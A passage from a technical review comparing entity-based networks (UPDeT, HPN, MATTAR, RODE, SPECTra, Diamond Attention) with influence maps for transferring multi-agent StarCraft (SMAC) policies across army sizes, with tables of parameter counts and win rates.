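where d is the length of a key. A large product q_i·k_j means that item j matters to item i, and the division makes the weights w_ij add up to 1. UPDeT has two layers of attention, each with three heads, which are parallel copies of this calculation with different weight matrices.

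Nothing here depends on the number of units except how often the network repeats each calculation:

| | 3m | 8m |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the observation | 6 | 16 |
| Weights in the embedding layer | 160 | 160 |
| Items, including memory | 7 | 17 |
| Pairs of items to compare, per head and layer | 49 | 289 |
| Action values | 9 | 14 |

In SMAC's standard format, a single embedding layer for all units can give an enemy and a teammate identical embeddings. The features of an enemy within shooting range and a teammate in sight both start with a 1, followed by distance, position and health. If these values match, the attention step can't distinguish the two units. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) later avoided this by using separate embedding layers for the agent itself, its teammates and its enemies.

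### Making the order of units irrelevant

SMAC lists units by ID number, and an ordinary network has to learn separately what to do for each order. An entity-based network can rule this out by design. Let X be the list of units and g any reordering of it. A function f is permutation invariant if

f(gX) = f(X),

and permutation equivariant if

f(gX) = g f(X).

The value of moving north should be invariant to the order in which the enemies are listed. The attack values should be equivariant, so if enemies 1 and 3 swap places in the list, their attack values should swap too, and nothing else should change.

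A state made up of m units of the same kind can be written in m! different orders (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *API*). Hao, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks*, give an example in which each unit has one feature with 30 possible values. Two units have 900 ordered combinations, but 465 if order is ignored. For five units, ignoring order reduces the number from 24.3 million to 278,256, about 1% as many.

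The simplest invariant network is called Deep Sets. It passes every unit through the same function φ, adds up the results, and passes the sum through another function ρ:

f(X) = ρ(Σ_j φ(x_j)).

This design applies a single shared function to every unit and adds the outputs, so the order of the units doesn't affect the result. But when Hao and colleagues used it in QMIX, it did worse than ordinary QMIX, especially on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. They think this is because the shared function is too limited to treat different units differently.

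Their own design, the hyper policy network (HPN), gives each unit its own weights without making the order matter. A hypernetwork reads a unit's features x_j and produces a weight matrix for that unit alone:

z = Σ_j x_j · W_in(x_j)

value of attacking enemy j = h · W_out(x_j).

Here z summarises the battle, and an ordinary recurrent network turns it into h, which also contains memory. Units with the same features get the same weights, regardless of their position in the list. With a hidden size of 64, the hypernetwork produces 320 input weights for each Marine. Units out of sight are encoded as zeros, so they add nothing to the sum.

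To show the effect of the extra flexibility, Hao and colleagues trained several networks to predict the product of two whole numbers between 1 and 30. The mean squared error was 1,401 for Deep Sets, 49 for attention and 6 for HPN. In SMAC, QMIX with HPN reached a 100% win rate in almost all of the hard and super-hard scenarios within ten million timesteps. UPDeT generally beat ordinary QMIX too, but not HPN. Giving ordinary QMIX more weights than HPN did not improve its results, so network size can't explain HPN's lead.

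They also tried two simpler ways of dealing with order. The first, similar to ACE's random slots, trained an ordinary network on shuffled copies of its inputs. This helped on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but training collapsed on the other three maps tested. The second sorted units by type and distance, which helped slightly on two maps and hurt on two. A unit that moves a little closer can change position in the sorted list, and different weights then apply to it.

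### Scoring each attack from its own target

Reading units separately isn't enough if the attack actions remain a fixed list. Hu and colleagues tested this by scrambling the link between enemies and attacks in UPDeT, so that an attack's value no longer came from its target. On 5m_vs_6m, the scrambled version did worse than an ordinary recurrent network. A version that merged all units into one summary before choosing an action also did worse than the recurrent network.

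When Hao and colleagues added HPN's attack scoring to the weak Deep Sets network without changing its input, the network went from performing worse than ordinary QMIX to performing better. This result and the drop in MaskMA's performance with a padded action list are strong evidence that the output layer matters at least as much as the input.

The single attack action used with influence maps avoids this problem in a different way, because the network has no enemies to match to outputs. The experiments show that a network that chooses among enemies should receive each candidate's features when it scores the attack. They don't show that a network that always attacks the nearest target would need separate unit features.

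Scoring attacks this way lets agents target wounded enemies, but they don't always do so. Hu and colleagues describe a UPDeT agent on 3m that attacked the enemy with the lowest health. Park and colleagues show another UPDeT agent that moved away when, in their view, it should have killed a badly wounded enemy, while their own network attacked. Each case is a single moment from a game, so neither is much evidence of how often agents make such choices.

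### What still changes with army size

A network that accepts 50 units may still handle them badly if it was trained with six. Suppose the most important enemy has an attention score 2 higher than every other item, and the other items all have equal scores. That enemy gets 55% of the attention among the 7 items in 3m, 32% among the 17 in 8m, and 13% among the 51 in 25m. A policy that learned to react to a strong signal on 3m would receive a much weaker one on 25m, even if the enemy's features were the same.

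HPN adds up units instead of averaging them, so the sum for eight similar enemies is almost three times the sum for three. The sum can leave the range seen in training, as it can in a sector summary or an influence map. Averaging limits the range but makes the number of units harder to infer. If a UPDeT agent attended equally to every item, enemies would get 43% of its attention on 3m and 47% on 8m, which has five more enemies.

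Entity-based networks also don't handle features that differ between unit types. An embedding layer built for the five numbers that describe a Marine can't take the eight that describe each unit in 2s3z. The designer has to choose a common format in advance, with room for every feature and unit type, which is a form of padding. The padding is small because each unit has few features, and their number doesn't grow with the size of the armies.

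Encodings of the same length can again have different meanings. In SMACv2, Park and colleagues moved a policy from Terran armies to Zerg armies. The two races have the same number of features per unit, so the network runs without changes, but a flag that stood for one Terran unit now stands for a Zerg unit with different strengths.

### Fine-tuning in larger battles

Hu and colleagues trained UPDeT on 3m, then continued training it on 5m and 7m. They also transferred a policy from 7m to 3m. They compared UPDeT with a recurrent network that kept its middle layer but got new input and output layers in each scenario. UPDeT needed at least ten times fewer timesteps to converge than this network and about 100 times fewer than training from scratch. The recurrent network was a weak baseline because its new layers started from random weights. A padded network would have been a harder test because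 it could have kept all its trained weights.

For these experiments, UPDeT used a training method called VDN, which adds up the agents' values to get the team's value:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n.

Summing the agents' Q-values works for any number of agents. QMIX instead combines them with a mixing network whose size depends on the number of agents, so UPDeT with QMIX isn't fully reusable even though each agent's own network is.

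Hao and colleagues also used VDN when they moved HPN policies from 5m to 12m, from 5m_vs_6m to 8m_vs_10m, and from 3s_vs_3z to 3s_vs_5z. Continuing to train the old weights worked better than training from scratch. However, *SPECTra* reports parameter counts for HPN that grow by exactly 64 per extra agent, even with VDN. The likely cause is a one-hot agent ID in the input. If so, removing the ID would allow the policy to be moved without changes.

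Park and colleagues went further and made the mixing network independent of team size. They compute its weights using attention between the agents, then take absolute values because QMIX requires these weights to be non-negative. The next table gives the total number of weights, including those in the mixing network, in thousands for SMACv2's Terran battles.

| Method | 5 vs 5 | 10 vs 10 | 20 vs 20 |
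|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTra with its own mixing network | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| UPDeT with QMIX | 79.0 | 122.0 | 236.9 |
| HPN with QMIX | 134.1 | 177.4 | 292.9 |

Because everything could be reused, 30% of the training could go to five-against-five battles and the remaining 70% to a larger target. This split beat spending all of the training on the target. The comparison meets the standard of strong transfer, and memorised moves can't explain the result in SMACv2. SPECTra also did well against UPDeT and HPN when moved from five units a side to ten, both within the Protoss race and from Terran to Zerg. But the paper presents these results as smoothed learning curves without a table of final win rates, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is.

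### Describing the new task to the policy

Most entity-based policies receive no explicit information about which scenario they are in. MATTAR, introduced by Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling*, adds a short list of numbers that describes the task. It trains one policy on three or four source scenarios at once, each with its own fixed description z_i. A second network learns to predict the next observation and reward from the current situation and the description.

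In a new scenario, the policy's weights stay frozen. The method searches for a mixture of the old descriptions that best predicts what happens there:

z_new = Σ μ_i · z_i, where every μ_i ≥ 0 and Σ μ_i = 1.

For 4m, the best mixture gave 5m a share of 61%. For 10m_vs_12m, it gave 43% each to 5m and 10m_vs_11m. Qin and colleagues suggest that agents in the larger battle split into groups of about five, so tactics from 5m apply within each group. Finding the mixture takes 50,000 timesteps in the new scenario, so MATTAR's results are not strictly zero-shot, although the policy itself gets no further training.

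MATTAR and UPDeT were compared on scenarios that neither had trained on. Each figure is an average over five runs, with 32 test games per run. In MMM3, each side has Marines, Marauders (heavier infantry) and a Medivac.

| New scenario | MATTAR | UPDeT, best source | UPDeT, average source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 94% | 42% | 17% |
| 8m | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 9m_vs_10m | 84% | 92% | 46% |
| 4m_vs_5m | 2% | 0% | 0% |
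| 3s4z | 99% | 98% | 57% |
| 4s7z | 73% | 29% | 14% |
| 2s3z_vs_2s4z | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MMM3 | 86% | 70% | 35% |

These win rates are high for new scenarios, but the Marine policies had trained only on Marine battles, and the policies for Stalkers and Zealots only on battles with those units. The table includes no transfer from Marines to a mixed army. The policies also failed almost completely on 4m_vs_5m and 2s3z_vs_2s4z, where one extra enemy makes a small battle much harder.

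UPDeT, whose source scenarios all had at least five Marines a side, did far better on 8m than on 3m, so a smaller battle is evidently not always an easier transfer target.

The comparison favours MATTAR in one way, because it learned from several scenarios while each UPDeT policy learned from one. The "best source" column partly makes up for this, but identifying the best source requires playing test games in the target scenario. The average is closer to the result of picking a source blindly.

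Qin and colleagues consider the task descriptions indispensable because replacing them with zeros greatly lowered win rates. But the policy had never trained with an all-zero description. Its win rate fell from 100% to 15% on 2s3z, one of its training scenarios, and that drop has nothing to do with transfer. A better test would train a policy without descriptions from the start. Even with zeros, the original policy won every game on 6m, 7m, 8m and 10m, so battles between equal numbers of Marines seem to need little or no information about the task.

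Fine-tuning helped in harder scenarios. After two million timesteps on 10m_vs_12m, the transferred policy won about 86% of its games, compared with about 40% for training from scratch. On MMM6, where the enemy has three more Marines and one more Marauder, it won about 35% after 0.8 million timesteps, while the policy trained from scratch had not yet won a game. The sample in these experiments was small, with two source models and two runs each, but it included some of the variation between source models, unlike the influence-map study's 31 runs from a single saved model.

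### Three times as many agents on corridor

In *RODE*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020) increased army size the most among these SMAC tests. They trained a policy for five million timesteps on corridor, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, and ran it in similar battles with more units on both sides. With three times as many agents, it still won 50% of its games without further policy training.

RODE first learns a list of 20 numbers for every action that captures the action's effect on the observation and the reward. It then groups actions with similar effects into roles. On corridor, it found three groups: attacking, moving toward the enemy and moving away. Every few timesteps, each agent picks a role and then chooses only among that role's actions. The value of an action a is the product of two lists,

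Q(a) = z_τ · z_a,

where z_τ summarises what the agent has seen and done, and z_a represents the action.

When a larger battle adds new attack actions, the method collects some games from that battle. For each new action, it finds the old actions with the most similar effects and uses the average of their representations. This lets the output grow, but it limits the choice of targets. If two new attacks match the same old actions, they get the same representation and therefore the same value, even if one of the enemies is nearly dead. The policy can then choose to attack, but it can't rank one target above the other. This may matter little against 24 identical Zerglings, which each have little health.

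RODE uses a fixed-length observation rather than entity-based input. Wang and colleagues sorted units by distance and included only the nearest five allies and 24 enemies. The result is therefore as much evidence for cutting the list of units to a fixed size as for flexible networks. An agent surrounded by Zerglings probably loses little by ignoring distant ones. The test also needed games in the new scenario to match the actions, so, like MATTAR's, it isn't strictly zero-shot.

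### Random ranks and the move from 2s3z to 3s5z

Identical networks have trouble dividing up work. If two agents with the same weights receive equivalent observations, they give every action the same score and will tend to act alike. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (May 2026) addresses this with a method called Diamond Attention. At every timestep, each agent draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team. Agent i then ignores every teammate with a lower number, which the method achieves by adding a mask to the attention scores:

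M_ik = 0 if r_k ≥ r_i, and −∞ otherwise.

A score of −∞ gives an attention weight of zero. The agent with the highest rank number attends only to the enemies, while the agent with the lowest also attends to all its teammates. The ranks change at every timestep.

The policy trained with the mask for 1.2 million timesteps on 2s3z in SMAClite won 83.2% of its games there and 49.7% on 3s5z. The version without the mask won 100% on 2s3z and 0% on 3s5z. Replacing the mask with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, gave the same results as removing it, so randomness alone was not enough for the policy to transfer.

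Attention can probably transfer without random ranks. UPDeT has no such mask, yet in the tests by Qin and colleagues, its policies trained on the other two Stalker and Zealot scenarios must have averaged at least 32% on 3s5z, given the best result of 91% and the mean of 52%. Those tests used the real game and a different training method, and one of the two source scenarios was the very similar 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Still, they suggest that the 0% comes from these particular variants and not from attention in general. The 2026 paper doesn't include a test of UPDeT, and it doesn't report how much the StarCraft results varied between training runs.

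A win rate of 49.7% is also not far above that of a simple script that attacks the closest enemy, which won 42% of games on 3s5z in the original SMAC. The two simulators may differ in difficulty, however.

The same paper shows that a policy that accepts any number of players does not necessarily work with a new number. In a simple game where players must all choose different actions, policies with random ranks succeeded every time with two players and two actions, and with three players and three actions, when they were trained on the same version. A policy trained with two players and three actions failed every time with three players, even though its network could accept the extra player.

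### Separate units or a map?

Entity-based networks have a clear advantage in choosing targets because they can score a wounded enemy differently from a healthy one and apply the same preference to any number of enemies. A policy with nearest-target attack can hit a wounded enemy only by moving closer to it than to any other enemy. HPN's near-perfect results on 5m_vs_6m, where the nearest-target script won no games, fit this advantage, although learned movement must account for part of the gap.

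Shared target numbers can still help a team agree on whom to attack, but a fully order-independent network does not use them. At the start of a battle, when all enemies have full health, agents in different places may rank them differently. Once an enemy is wounded, its lower health gives every agent that can see it the same reason to attack it.

Neither approach is clearly better at handling different unit types. A list of units can include the type flags and shields that the influence map leaves out. But a network trained on influence maps of Marines alone can accept a mixed army, while an entity-based network needs a common feature format planned in advance, and training it on 3m, which has only Marines, would leave its weights for the type flags untrained.

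Full attention compares every unit with every other, so the computation grows as n²d, where n is the number of units and d is the length of the vector representing each unit. Park and colleagues reduce this to nd by comparing only the agent's own unit with all the units, and Qin and colleagues use a similar shortcut. On 25m, this means 50 comparisons per attention head instead of 2,500. In five-against-five tests, the reduced version also learned to play better than full attention.

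An influence map requires the same large amount of computation per agent in every battle. The first layer for one local map and the MAIM takes 349,760 multiplications. One attention head with 32 numbers per unit takes about 2,300 multiplications to compare and combine the six units of 3m, and 160,000 for the 50 units of 25m. UPDeT has six such heads across its two layers, so full attention on 25m could take more multiplications than the map's first layer. Attention with a single query per agent would still take far fewer. These figures exclude the other layers and the work of drawing the map.

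The map network is also larger than the alternatives. On 8m_vs_9m, the complete agent network has about 33,000 weights in ordinary QMIX, 73,000 in HPN and 96,000 in UPDeT, all far fewer than in the map network's first layer alone. The map's advantage is its simple structure, which any network that takes a list of numbers can use without attention or hypernetworks. The eight-direction summary of Shao and colleagues shares this advantage with only about 10,000 weights.

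The two approaches also differ in what agents know while they play. UPDeT, HPN and MATTAR agents choose actions from their own observations and memory, and only the training method uses the global state. The influence-map agents also use the MAIM. Designers could remove this difference by leaving out the MAIM or by giving an entity-based network a list of every unit on the battlefield. Diamond Attention also needs communication during play, although its random numbers contain no information about the enemy.

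### The missing head-to-head test

None of these studies compares influence maps with an entity-based network under equal conditions. The papers on UPDeT, HPN, MATTAR, RODE, SPECTra and Diamond Attention have no influence-map baseline, and the two central influence-map studies have no entity-based one. Their published win rates can't fill the gap, because almost everything about the tests differs:

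| Study | Simulator | Transfer | Training before transfer | Use of the new scenario before testing | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SMAC | corridor to three times as many agents | 5 million steps | Games to match new actions | 50% |
| Qin and colleagues | SMAC | Four Marine battles to 3m | About 2 million steps | 50,000 steps to describe the task | 94% |
| *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* | SMAClite | 2s3z to 3s5z | 1.2 million steps | None | 49.7% |

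The reported percentages are not directly comparable. MATTAR's 94% is the highest, but this doesn't justify ranking it first, since 3m is an easy battle and tripling the army on corridor is a much larger change. Siddiqua and colleagues give 15% for their influence-map policy on 3m, but that policy had never trained with Marines. Even two results from SMAC itself may come from different versions of StarCraft II.

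MaskMA's results have the same limitation, because learning from recorded games spared it the exploration that an influence-map policy had to do for itself.

A fair test would train both kinds of network with the same algorithm, on the same source scenarios and for the same number of steps, and give both only local observations. It should also vary the input and the attack rule independently. A network that processes units one by one can have a single attack action that targets the nearest enemy, and a network that processes a map can score each enemy by combining its encoding of the map with that enemy's features. Training all four combinations on 3m and 5m_vs_6m, then running them on 8m and 8m_vs_9m before and after fine-tuning, would show whether the map, the attack rule or both account for differences in transfer.
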